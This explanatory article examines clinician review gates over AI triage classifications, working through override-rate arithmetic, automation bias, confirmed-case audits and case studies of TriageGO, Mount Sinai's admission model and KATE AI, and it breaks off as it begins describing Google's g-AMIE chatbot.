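# Clinician review of AI classifications at clinical intake, and what overrides reveal about AI failures

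## How a review gate works and what an override rate measures

Clinical intake is the first contact at which someone records a patient's problem and sorts the patient to an urgency level, a service or a clinician. It happens at an emergency department's triage desk, on a telephone advice line or through an online form. Nurses and other staff used to do all of this sorting, but software now does part of it. An AI system uses what the patient reports and a few measurements to classify the patient's urgency, likely condition or route of care.

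In many of these systems, the AI's classification takes effect only after a clinician confirms or replaces it. This step is called a review gate. An override is a clinician's decision to replace or reject the AI's classification, and the override rate is the share of reviewed classifications that clinicians override. The gate exists to stop errors from reaching patients, but it also leaves a record of agreements and disagreements. An override shows only that the clinician and the AI disagreed, so this record can't by itself serve as a running test of the AI. A confirmation shows even less, because clinicians can confirm a classification without checking it.

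### One patient at the triage desk

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman walks into an American emergency department and tells the triage nurse that she has had a cough for four days and feels worn out. The nurse measures a heart rate of 108, a respiratory rate of 24, a temperature of 38.2 °C and an oxygen saturation of 94%, and types in the complaint.

Most American emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four decision points, which the nurse takes in order. At point A, the nurse assigns level 1 if the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. At point B, the nurse assigns level 2 if the situation is high-risk, if the patient is confused, lethargic or disoriented, or if there is severe pain or distress. At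 point C, the nurse estimates how many different types of resource the visit will use and assigns level 5 for none, level 4 for one and level 3 for more than one. Blood tests and a chest X-ray count as two. At point D, the nurse checks the vital signs. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, a respiratory rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse must reconsider whether the patient belongs at a more urgent level.

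The software chooses a level by a different method. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, an economic evaluation at several US hospitals, describes a tool that estimates the probability of three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. It bases these estimates on the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems. If the probability of critical care or surgery crosses a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation on screen within seconds, with a short written explanation, and can assign a different level. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* reports that nurses in nine emergency departments in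 Shanghai use a comparable system, which recommends a level from I to IV.

Suppose the screen shows level 3. The nurse also chooses 3 at first, because she expects the patient to need blood tests and an X-ray. But the heart rate and respiratory rate are both above their limits, so at point D she reassesses the patient and notices that the woman has named the wrong day of the week. The daughter says her mother was sharp yesterday. New confusion is a reason for level 2, so the nurse enters 2 and gives her reason. Level 2 becomes the patient's acuity level, and the change is logged as an override.

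The nurse had a fact that the software lacked, which suggests the override was right but doesn't prove it. The woman may be hard of hearing and have misheard the question. Settling the matter requires adjudication, a later judgement of which classification was correct, made by independent experts or based on the patient's outcome. The nurse's level can't serve as the standard just because a human chose it. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned the correct level 59% of the time, and other research that puts their accuracy at decision point B, the step that led to this override, at about 43%.

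### Before the action, after it, or for a sample only

The worked case is an example of approval before action. *Clinical AI in Radiology* similarly defines human-in-the-loop oversight as review and correction of a model's outputs before they influence a patient's care. Only this arrangement is a review gate in the strict sense. It gives the clinician a chance to prevent harm in every case, but it requires their attention even in the great majority of cases, where there is nothing to correct.

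A hospital can instead let the classification take effect and have someone review it later. For example, the software puts a patient in the routine queue at nine, and a nurse goes through the queue at noon. A specification from HL7, a standards body for health data, already allows for "system actions" that the record software may apply without user intervention. If the classification was wrong, an override at noon corrects it only after the patient has waited three hours. The later review is also a different kind of judgement, because by then the nurse may know how the patient has fared.

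The third arrangement is to review a sample of cases, mainly to check the system rather than to protect individual patients. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person halts or corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor the system's behaviour over many cases in order to retrain it, redesign it or restrict its use. Its example is software that checks head CT scans for bleeding. The radiologist on duty overrides individual results, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. If a pattern emerges, a governance committee can restrict the software to certain groups of patients. Reviewing a sample protects hardly any patients directly, but the reviewer can spend far longer on each case than a triage nurse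 can, and if the sample is random, the findings apply to all the cases it was drawn from.

Gaube and colleagues point out that one person may fill several of these roles; for example, a radiologist who corrects a result can also report that she keeps having to make the same correction. An intake service can likewise run a gate for every patient and audit a sample of what passes through it, and it more or less has to do both, as the arithmetic below shows.

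### What the gate has to log

If the log records only "confirmed" or "overridden", nobody can work out later why the nurse and the AI disagreed. The log also needs the AI's output and the model version, because a software update may change the override rate. It needs to show what was on the nurse's screen at the time, including any explanation or probability given with the AI's level and whether a vital sign was missing. It should also show whether she had chosen her own level before the AI's appeared. Finally, it needs the level she chose, because changing a 3 to a 2 and changing a 3 to a 4 are disagreements in opposite directions.

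The reason for an override matters because some overrides have nothing to do with the AI's accuracy. The Emergency Nurses Association warns of a "dangerous but not uncommon practice" in which colleagues press the triage nurse to downgrade patients because the department is full. Unless someone records the reason, such a downgrade looks the same in the log as a correction of the AI. The handbook asks nurses to document the reason whenever they amend a level after a change in the patient's condition. A review gate would benefit from the same practice, especially since clinicians' free-text comments can point to a particular fault.

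The log should also record the time between when the recommendation appears and when the clinician decides. A confirmation after two seconds is weak evidence of review, although some patients are easy and an experienced nurse is quick. Finally, the log should record what later happened to the patient, because without it adjudicators have little evidence to judge by.

Existing standards cover part of this list. Under HL7's CDS Hooks specification, a decision-support service sends its advice to the clinician's record system as a "card", and the record system can send back a message about what the clinician did. The message must identify the card, give the outcome as "accepted" or "overridden", and state the time of the action. A reason and a free-text comment are optional, and HL7 prescribes no standard list of reasons. The message has no field for the model's version, how long the clinician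 looked, or what became of the patient, so a hospital has to add these from other sources. When a clinician ignores the card, the service receives no message. A true gate closes this last gap because the nurse must confirm or override to continue, but some people who would have ignored the advice will click "confirm" instead.

### Automation bias and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without weighing the evidence against it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, human factors researchers first described it in aviation, and researchers studying clinical decision support later found it in medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that result from it: errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice despite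 having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which clinicians fail to act because the system did not prompt them to.

The triage nurse would have made an error of commission if she had noticed the woman's confusion and confirmed level 3 anyway because the screen showed 3. She would have made an error of omission if the absence of a high-risk warning had kept her from looking for confusion at all. Omission errors are harder to see from outside because they leave behind no contrary evidence that the clinician disregarded, but they may be no rarer. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise alerts than when they had no software. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical decision support, calls the tendency behind such lapses "AI Omission Trust"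 and describes it as treating a missing alert or a low-risk score as active reassurance. The two kinds of error overlap somewhat when a classifier assigns every patient a level, because a "4" on the screen is both advice and the absence of a warning.

Under-reliance is the opposite fault, in which clinicians reject or ignore correct AI output. *MDEF-AI* attributes it to distrust, or to a mismatch between the AI's answer and the clinician's intuition. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, found reports of both faults. It also found reports of clinicians whose trust collapsed after they saw the system make a mistake, even though its performance stayed within the expected range.

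Reviewers can miss errors for reasons other than bias. Gaube and colleagues treat the reviewer's work as signal detection, in which she gathers cues until she has enough evidence to intervene. The cues have to be available, and she has to notice them and interpret them correctly. If the woman had been alone and had happened to get the day right, the nurse would have had no cue and could have missed an error even while fully alert. Signal detection also explains why it is hard to reduce automation bias and under-reliance together. A nurse who overrides on less evidence will catch more of the AI's errors but will also reject more of its correct answers. Better cues can reduce both kinds of mistake.

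### The arithmetic of overrides

Let e be the AI's error rate, the share of its classifications that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of those wrong classifications that the reviewer overrides. Let n be the rate of needless overrides, the share of the right classifications that the reviewer overrides all the same. Overrides come from both groups, so

override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·n

Automation bias lowers c, and under-reliance raises n. The formula assumes that each patient has one correct classification. For simplicity, the example below also assumes that every override of a wrong classification corrects it, though in practice nurses will sometimes change a wrong 4 to a wrong 3 when the patient needed a 2.

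A hypothetical clinic has 10,000 intakes in a year, and its AI misclassifies 8% of them, or 800. Reviewers catch 60% of those errors, or 480, and miss the other 320. They also needlessly override 4% of the 9,200 correct classifications, or 368. The clinic therefore records 848 overrides, of which 57% catch real errors. The table compares this year with two others, one in which the reviewers have grown passive and one in which the AI has grown worse.

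| | First year | Passive reviewers | Worse AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| Catch rate (c) | 60% | 20% | 41.5% |
| Needless override rate (n) | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| AI errors | 800 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Errors caught | 480 | 160 | 498 |
| Needless overrides | 368 | 184 | 352 |
| All overrides | 848 | 344 | 850 |
| Errors that pass | 320 | 640 | 702 |

In the second year, overrides fall from 848 to 344, although the AI has not changed and twice as many of its errors now pass. A manager who looked only at the number of overrides would wrongly conclude that the AI had improved, or that staff had learned to trust a good tool.

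The third year is more troubling. The AI makes 50% more errors, but reviewers catch a smaller share of them. These changes offset each other, so the override rate stays near 8.5% even as the number of missed errors rises from 320 to 702. This could happen if a model drifts while its users come to trust it more, since drift would increase errors and trust would reduce the share caught, though the two effects would balance this closely only by luck.

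The formula has three unknowns and the override rate is only one number, so even a perfectly measured rate cannot determine e, c or n. A flawless reviewer with an AI that was wrong 8.48% of the time would produce the same 848 overrides as the first year, and no error would pass. Having experts adjudicate every override would separate the catches from the needless overrides, and the catches would show what sort of errors the AI makes. But adjudicating overrides cannot count the errors that passed, because those are among the cases the reviewer confirmed. The first and third years would look much the same after adjudication, with 480 catches among 848 overrides in the first and 498 among 850 in the third.

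An override rate also can't show what kinds of errors an AI makes, because clinicians override only the errors they notice. When clinicians and the AI share a weakness, they agree, and no override is recorded. For example, the Emergency Nurses Association cites evidence that nurses are more likely to under-triage patients aged 65 and over, meaning they rate them as less urgent than their condition warrants. If an AI tends to do the same, this failure will produce few overrides because nurses tend to miss it too, which is also what makes it dangerous.

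A needless override replaces a correct level with a wrong one, so the errors left in the clinic's records are the errors that passed plus the needless overrides. By the table's figures, the clinic would have had 800 errors with no reviewers. It had 688 in the first year and 824 in the year of passive reviewers, when the gate added more errors than it removed. In general, a gate lowers the number of errors only if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·n, which means that more than half of the overrides must be real catches. This counts all errors alike, which no clinician would. Needlessly raising a patient from 3 to 2 keeps a bed from someone else for a while, whereas leaving a patient with sepsis at 3 can be fatal. A gate that added many errors of the first sort to prevent a few of the second might be well worth having.

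### How realistic the numbers are

An error rate of 8% is within the range of published figures, insofar as they are comparable. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, reports under-triage in 2% to 17.2% of assessments and over-triage in 8% to 29%. The review suggests that the lowest under-triage figure may reflect a stricter definition, which counted a case only if harm was possible. So e depends on what the adjudicators agree to call an error, and a clinic has to settle that definition before it can calculate anything.

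A catch rate of 60% looks optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians reviewing the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. Checking a drafted message is different from checking an acuity level, but if the clinic's reviewers caught 30% of errors, 560 would pass in the first year instead of 320.

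The rate of needless overrides can also be far higher than 4%. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. People usually take this to mean that most such alerts are useless, but the paper argues that each override is a signal because it records what an expert preferred for a particular patient. That is a fair point, but the formula depends on whether the alert was correct, and a clinician's preference doesn't establish that.

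The catch rate c may also change with the error rate e. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and this miss rate fell as cancerous images became more common. The students were not clinicians and had no AI advice, but if the effect carries over to review gates, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the AI's errors as it makes fewer of them. Suppose that a new version of the AI halves the clinic's error rate from 8% to 4%, and the catch rate drops from 60% to 30%. The number of errors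 that pass would fall from 320 to 280, rather than to the 160 expected if the catch rate had stayed at 60%.

How accurate, then, does the AI have to be? Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to answer this with a simulation, published in the journal *JMIR Nursing*. The core of it is a single product:

error = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

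Reliance is the probability that the clinician follows the AI. In the clinic's terms, the rate of errors that pass review is e·(1 − c). For the first year this is 0.08 × 0.4, or 3.2%, which corresponds to the 320 errors in the table. Tajima then let reliance vary with the AI's accuracy, the nurse's experience and the complexity of the task, and solved for the lowest accuracy that would keep the error below a chosen target.

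In Tajima's simulation, a novice doing a complex task needs an AI that is right at least 89% of the time to keep errors under 10%, and at least 78% of the time to keep them under 20%. A nurse with ten years' experience doing a simple task needs one that is right at least 81% and 54% of the time, respectively. The novice needs a more accurate AI because the novice rarely overrides it. When the AI is 90% accurate, the simulated novice follows about 94% of its advice on complex tasks and so catches only about 6% of its errors. When Tajima assumed that the novice followed wrong advice half as often, the accuracy needed to keep errors under 20% fell from 78% to 52%.

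The simple product assumes that a clinician who departs from the AI is always right. Tajima therefore ran a second version that added the clinician's own errors:

error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p)

Here R is reliance, A is the AI's accuracy and p is the accuracy of the clinician when judging alone. Experienced nurses doing simple tasks often don't follow the AI, so some errors remain however accurate it is, because the nurses override correct answers, as in the clinic example. If they are right 80% of the time on their own, even a perfect AI leaves 8.6% of decisions wrong, and if they are right 70% of the time or less, no AI can bring errors under 10%.

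The percentages are not a sound basis for purchasing policy. Tajima fitted the link between accuracy and reliance to three experiments in which crowdworkers, rather than nurses, used a classifier to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima presents the thresholds as illustrative and puts more weight on their order across users and tasks, but that order depends a good deal on coefficients for experience and complexity that Tajima set from theory and earlier literature. These limitations don't undermine the model's structure, in which the number of errors that reach patients depends on more than the AI's accuracy alone.

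### Auditing the cases that nobody disputed

A confirmed-case audit adjudicates a random sample of the classifications that clinicians accepted, to find errors they missed. In the clinic's first year, reviewers accepted 9,152 classifications, and 320 (3.5%) were wrong. In the year with the worse AI, they accepted 9,150, and 702 (7.7%) were wrong. A random sample of 300 accepted cases from each year would turn up about 10 errors in the first year and about 23 in the year with the worse AI. The audit would show the difference that the override rate concealed, and would require re-examining about 3% of each year's accepted cases.

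If the adjudicators find no errors in a sample, the result still sets an upper limit on the error rate. If 1% of all accepted classifications were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 in a row without an error would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%. A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the error rate among accepted cases below about 1%, with 95% confidence. More generally, the upper limit after n cases without an event is 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials that report no harms. For the clinic's 9,152 accepted cases, a limit of 1% still allows up to about 90 errors.

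The audit, combined with an adjudication of the overrides, supplies what the formula lacked. In the first year, 480 overrides caught AI errors. Based on the audit, an estimated 3.5% of the 9,152 accepted cases, or 320, were also errors. The AI therefore made about 800 errors in 10,000 intakes (e = 8%), and reviewers caught 480 of them (c = 60%). Reviewers also needlessly overrode 368 of the 9,200 correct classifications (n = 4%). These estimates are rough. Ten errors in a sample of 300 are compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 6% among accepted cases, which would mean that reviewers passed between 170 and 550 errors and caught between 47% and 74% of the total. A sample of this size can reveal a failing gate but is too small to rank two decent ones. It also provides almost no information about a group of patients who contribute only a dozen cases, so a clinic that worries about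 its older patients has to draw a separate sample of them.

A more direct way to measure the catch rate is to present clinicians with known errors. *From model failure to system harm*, a September 2026 paper on healthcare AI safety, advises developers to test how users respond when advice is incorrect and when it is deliberately withheld. Withholding advice tests whether clinicians catch errors of omission, which a log can hardly show. But testers cannot assign wrong acuity levels to real patients, so these tests need simulated ones, and clinicians who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they would on a busy shift.

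Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 papers, 57 of which measured clinicians' trust in AI. Of those 57, 41 relied on clinicians' self-reports, and only six used measures of calibration, which compare clinicians' reliance on the AI with whether it was right. Only six of the 140 papers proposed continued monitoring of systems after deployment.

An audit also depends on how likely the adjudicators are to notice an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly anyone had looked for them, and the same question applies to an audit that finds no errors in a sample of 300. Adjudicators who see the AI's level and the nurse's confirmation before forming a view are open to the same bias whose effects they are trying to count. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, expert reviewers found four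 high-risk lesions that the AI had missed, so they were doing more than approving its output. But they knew the AI's result for each lesion, and the paper acknowledges that this may have influenced them. It is impossible to tell whether they would have found more missed lesions without that knowledge. Adjudicators of a confirmed-case audit should therefore work from the patient's complaint, the measurements and the later course of the illness, and set their own level before seeing the one on file.

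## Emergency triage: nurses who accept or change an AI urgency level

The software in the triage-desk example uses the same method as TriageGO, a commercial product developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University. One of them, Scott Levin, co-founded the company Stocastic in 2017 to sell it. The diagnostics firm Beckman Coulter later bought Stocastic, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022). By the end of 2022, nurses were using TriageGO in several Johns Hopkins hospitals and in others in Florida and Connecticut.

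Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested an AI triage tool in practice in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (*NEJM AI*). They compared care at three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States before and after nurses began using the tool. They also compared nurses who usually agreed with its recommendations with nurses who often didn't, which makes the study unusually useful for judging the value of overrides.

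### How TriageGO chooses a level

TriageGO is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts the patient by a series of simple questions about the data, and the software combines the trees' results into a probability. Each hospital gets its own version. The inputs are the same as in the triage-desk example, and the vital signs include systolic blood pressure.

Patients with a high enough chance of critical care or emergency surgery get level 1 or 2, and everyone else gets level 3, 4 or 5 depending on their chance of hospital admission. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* defines emergency surgery as any operation in a dedicated operating suite within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes next.

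The software produces its short written explanation from Shapley values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. Plain sentences are probably a good choice. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found that clinicians consider technical visualisations burdensome and prefer summaries in ordinary language.

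The nurse then indicates on the screen whether she agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, and assigns a level of her own. This records her response to the recommendation, but not the level she would have chosen without it.

Some disagreements between nurses and TriageGO arise because the Emergency Severity Index separates the lower levels by how many types of resource a patient will need, while TriageGO separates them by the patient's chance of admission. For example, a healthy 25-year-old who has had a mild stomach ache for two days may need blood tests and an ultrasound scan. Those are two types of resource, so the Index's handbook puts him at level 3. But he will almost certainly go home the same day, so TriageGO may well recommend level 4. A nurse who overrides that recommendation has applied the handbook correctly, even though the software has also estimated the patient's chance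 of admission correctly.

### Triage before and after the software

Nurses make many triage errors without AI. ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, summarises a study by Sax and colleagues of 5.3 million encounters at 21 hospitals that used the Emergency Severity Index. Nurses mistriaged about one patient in three. Only 66% of the patients who needed a life-stabilising intervention had received level 1 or 2. Mistriage was especially likely for patients with complex medical histories, those from poorer neighbourhoods and those who identified as Black.

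Between 50% and 70% of American emergency patients receive a level 3 rating, according to ACEP Now. These patients often wait a long time, while patients at levels 1 and 2 see a doctor within minutes and many at levels 4 and 5 go to a separate fast-track area. Software that could safely move some level 3 patients up or down would therefore help even if it never caught a dramatic error.

Taylor and colleagues analysed 174,648 visits from the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department introduced TriageGO. The departments introduced it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The table shows how the levels changed. The counts for levels 1 and 2 are the total minus the counts for the other levels.

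| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

Nurses moved many patients out of the middle urgency level, mostly to less urgent levels. They assigned level 1 or 2 to a smaller share of patients overall, but to a larger share of those who turned out to need critical care (83.1%, up from 78.8% before the change), so they rated a smaller share of these patients too low. Ratings did not improve in this way for patients who needed emergency surgery, even though TriageGO predicts the need for surgery and can recommend a high level on that basis alone.

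The median stay in the departments also fell, from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of that fall to the software after adjusting for other differences. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study, the most urgent patients waited over two hours less before going to critical care.

Shorter stays are weak evidence of better triage, because a department can shorten them by sending more people to the fast track, whether or not they belong there. The critical-care result is more reassuring, because careless downgrading would have lowered that figure. But the study didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it can't show whether the patients nurses moved to level 4 or 5 came to harm later.

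The design also cannot rule out other causes. Each department was studied for 180 days before and 180 days after its start date, so the two periods fell in opposite halves of the year, when different illnesses are common. The Covid-19 pandemic was changing who came to hospital too. Staggering the start dates helps only somewhat, because there were just three departments. No group of nurses worked without the software during the later period, so the study could not show what would have happened without it.

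Beckman Coulter, which owns TriageGO, funded the study. Levin co-wrote it with Jeremiah Hinson, Stocastic's chief medical officer, and others. Both list Beckman Coulter among their affiliations in a companion study, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025). There is no particular reason to doubt the counts, but analysts make many choices in a before-and-after study, such as which differences to adjust for. A repeat by researchers with no stake in the product would be very useful.

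### What agreement with the software shows about a nurse

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with TriageGO. Nurses with high agreement generally did better than the software would have done alone, and nurses with low agreement did worse than the software in every comparison.

A nurse who confirmed every recommendation would have the same results as the software. The high-agreement nurses did better than the software, so they can't all have been clicking "agree" without looking. On balance, their overrides must have corrected more errors than they introduced. The low-agreement nurses' overrides did more harm than good by the study's measures.

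*What if AI ran ER triage?* reports the researchers' warning that nurses who often agreed with the software may simply have been more skilled, and so better at telling when it was right. Their better results therefore don't establish that other nurses would improve by agreeing more.

Differences in nurses' skill alone could produce the pattern Taylor and colleagues found. Suppose each patient belongs at either level 1 or level 2, and the software chooses correctly 80% of the time. One nurse is right 90% of the time and another 60%. Neither looks at the software's answer, and their errors are independent of its errors. The better nurse agrees with the software when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of patients) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%), or 74% in all. The weaker nurse agrees with it for 48% + 8% = 56% of patients. The nurse who agrees with the software more often is therefore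 more accurate than it, and the nurse who agrees less often is less accurate, even though the software influenced neither of them.

TriageGO probably had some influence, since triage changed so much after it was introduced. But the comparison between nurses can't show how large that influence was. A trial could measure it by randomly assigning which shifts display the recommendation, then comparing each nurse's decisions with and without it.

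Low agreement also doesn't necessarily mean that the nurse is at fault. The study judged triage by the outcomes that TriageGO predicts, which favours the software. A man with severe pain from a kidney stone, for example, may warrant level 2 for his pain alone and still go home the same evening without surgery or intensive care. The nurse who followed the handbook and put him at level 2 would score worse on any measure that penalises over-triage. Some of the low-agreement nurses may have been assigning level 2 for pain in this way, though that wouldn't explain why they missed patients who did need critical care.

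The fault may instead lie in the model. Hong and colleagues found that AI's inability to register non-verbal cues is a major barrier to clinicians' trust in it. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, which the model's inputs may not include. If the model were at fault, several nurses would probably override it for the same kind of patient. If a single nurse disagrees with it about every kind of patient, the fault seems more likely to be the nurse's.

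Nurses may also see different patients. Those on night shifts see more intoxicated patients, and some nurses work mainly with children. If the software does badly with a certain group, the nurses who see that group will disagree with it more often. A fair comparison uses the same patients for the nurse and the software, because a nurse with difficult cases could look worse than the software's average even if she outperformed it on every case she saw.

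*Provider Discretion and Variation in Resource Allocation*, an economics study of triage nurses in 108 emergency departments, relied on quasi-random assignment, meaning that where patients went was close to random. It found many "inversions", in which sicker patients waited longer than healthier ones. An analysis of overrides could use the same method by including only shifts in which each patient goes to whichever nurse is free.

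If the comparison was fair, the low-agreement nurses would have scored better by accepting every recommendation, whatever led them to disagree. That would still be a poor reason to set nurses a target for agreement, because they could meet it by accepting recommendations without checking them. The hospital would lose the good overrides along with the bad ones.

### Mount Sinai: nurses' predictions added nothing to the model's

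*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (2025), a study at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, appears to contradict the idea that good nurses can improve on an AI. It covered 46,912 visits at six hospitals in September and October 2024. At the end of triage, 574 nurses recorded yes-or-no predictions of whether patients would be admitted. The researchers compared these predictions with those of a model they had trained on more than a million past visits.

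Digital Health Insights reported that the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Combining the two produced no significant gain in accuracy over the model alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*.

The nurses were still right in many of the disagreements. Exactly one side is right whenever the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, so the gap of 3.8 percentage points is the share of visits on which only the model was right minus the share on which only the nurse was. If they disagreed on a plausible 15% of visits, only the model was right on 9.4% and only the nurse on 5.6%, which would be more than 2,600 patients. But a formula that uses only the nurse's "yes" and the model's "no" can't tell these patients from the ones the model got right, so it is usually more accurate when it sides with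 the model.

The model may also have already been using what the nurses knew, because its inputs included the triage notes they had written. If a nurse noted that a patient looked unwell, her "yes" may have added little information beyond the note. TriageGO uses fewer inputs, so its users probably have more information that it lacks.

The Mount Sinai nurses also had a different task from nurses who review an AI urgency level. They made a prediction for every patient, including those about whom they had no strong opinion, whereas a reviewing nurse can leave the software's answer alone unless she has a reason to change it. Mount Sinai also pooled all 574 nurses, and Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that such a pool would mix nurses whose disagreements are valuable with nurses whose disagreements are mostly mistakes. The predictions were meant to forecast demand for beds, and a model can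 be excellent at predicting admission without being much of a guide to urgency. For example, a frail patient with a slow infection may be certain to need a bed and still be able to wait an hour for a doctor.

The study is evidence against treating every disagreement as equally informative. An average nurse's disagreement added nothing measurable when it came without a reason, but it might have with one, particularly if the reason drew on information unavailable to the model.

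### KATE AI: the nurse chooses first

At UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts, the nurse chooses an urgency level while KATE AI, software made by Mednition, reads the patient's record. The software alerts her only if its level differs from hers, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program*. She can then change her level or override KATE by keeping it.

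With this order, the nurse chooses an urgency level before she sees KATE's, so an initial disagreement reflects her own judgement. Her response to the alert then shows how much it influenced her. A log of her initial choice and her response would separate independent agreement from deference, which TriageGO's record can't do. But KATE gives no alert when its level matches hers, so nothing prompts her to recheck when both levels are wrong.

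KATE was also trained to do the nurse's task, which is to assign the correct Emergency Severity Index level, rather than to predict later outcomes. In *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used records from two hospitals and tested KATE on 729 randomly sampled cases for which clinicians had agreed on the right level. KATE matched that level 75.9% of the time and the hospitals' nurses 59.8%. On the boundary between levels 2 and 3, where a mistake can leave a very sick patient in the waiting room, KATE was right 80% of the time and the nurses 41.4%.

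The comparison was somewhat unfair to the nurses. The clinicians worked from the written triage record, so they could judge a nurse wrong for relying on something she had seen but not written down. The study's clinicians had also corrected many of the records used for training, so KATE was trained on their interpretation of the handbook. Mednition funded the work, and all but one of the authors were its employees or contract employees.

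While preparing the training data, the clinicians had reviewed 19,652 records on which an early version of KATE disagreed with the nurse. They kept the nurse's level in 40.5% of these and changed it in 59.4%, though not necessarily to KATE's predicted level. By the developer's own figures, then, a nurse who kept her level against that version would have been right about two times in five. But these were old records and no nurse had seen an alert, so the study can't show how often nurses override KATE or whether they are right when they do.

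Hospitals that use KATE report more accurate triage, but these accounts don't include override rates. UMass Memorial says its triage accuracy rose from 55% to 65%, though TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* gives the later figure as 65% to 70%. Inspira Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, reports that under-triage of high-risk patients fell from 51.1% to 39.9%. Those figures come from Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign*, which Mednition sponsored. Inspira also created two new nursing roles alongside the software. None of these accounts explains who judged the correct level. If KATE's own level was the standard, higher "accuracy" means only that nurses now agree with KATE more often.

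KATE and a nurse may disagree for several reasons. Ken Shanahan, who directs emergency nursing at UMass Memorial, told Worcester Business Journal that KATE may find in the records that a feverish patient is immunocompromised, which the patient hadn't mentioned. KATE may also raise an alert because the nurse swapped the heart rate and respiratory rate when entering them. That alert is useful, even though the level KATE recommends may be wrong because it is based on wrong data. A nurse can also reasonably keep her level if a patient explains that hospitals make him anxious and his heart always races in them.

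Shanahan also described a nurse who disagreed with KATE's rating of how ill a patient was. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure, and the nurse concluded that KATE had detected something she had missed. According to TechTarget, Shanahan said the staff were "definitely sold at that point". The override may well have been a mistake, but one seizure is weak evidence about the software. People don't tell similar stories about patients who were fine after an override, because nothing happened, so staff who learn only from memorable cases will tend to learn that overriding is dangerous.

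Nurses at UMass Memorial had feared that managers would use KATE to punish them, and the hospital assured their union that nobody would get into trouble for overriding it. Inspira uses performance dashboards on individual nurses to decide who needs more training. That may be good for teaching, but it could make the override record less reliable as a check on the AI. A nurse who expects her disagreements to appear on a dashboard has a reason to accept KATE's level whenever she is unsure, which is often when her own opinion would be most useful.

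## Chatbots that interview the patient before a clinician decides

A triage nurse can see the patient and has usually asked the questions herself. When a chatbot conducts the interview, the clinician who reviews its conclusion may know the patient only from the transcript. If the chatbot never asked about blood in the vomit, nothing in the transcript will contradict a diagnosis of a mild illness. The reviewer therefore has to judge both whether the interview covered enough and whether the conclusion follows from it.

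### How g-AMIE interviews a patient

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research chatbot from Google that questions patients by text and works out possible diagnoses. In July 2025, Google researchers presented a version called g-AMIE (the "g" stands for "guardrailed"), which leaves all individual medical advice to a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines such advice as any patient-specific diagnosis or recommendation for treatment, tests or referral.

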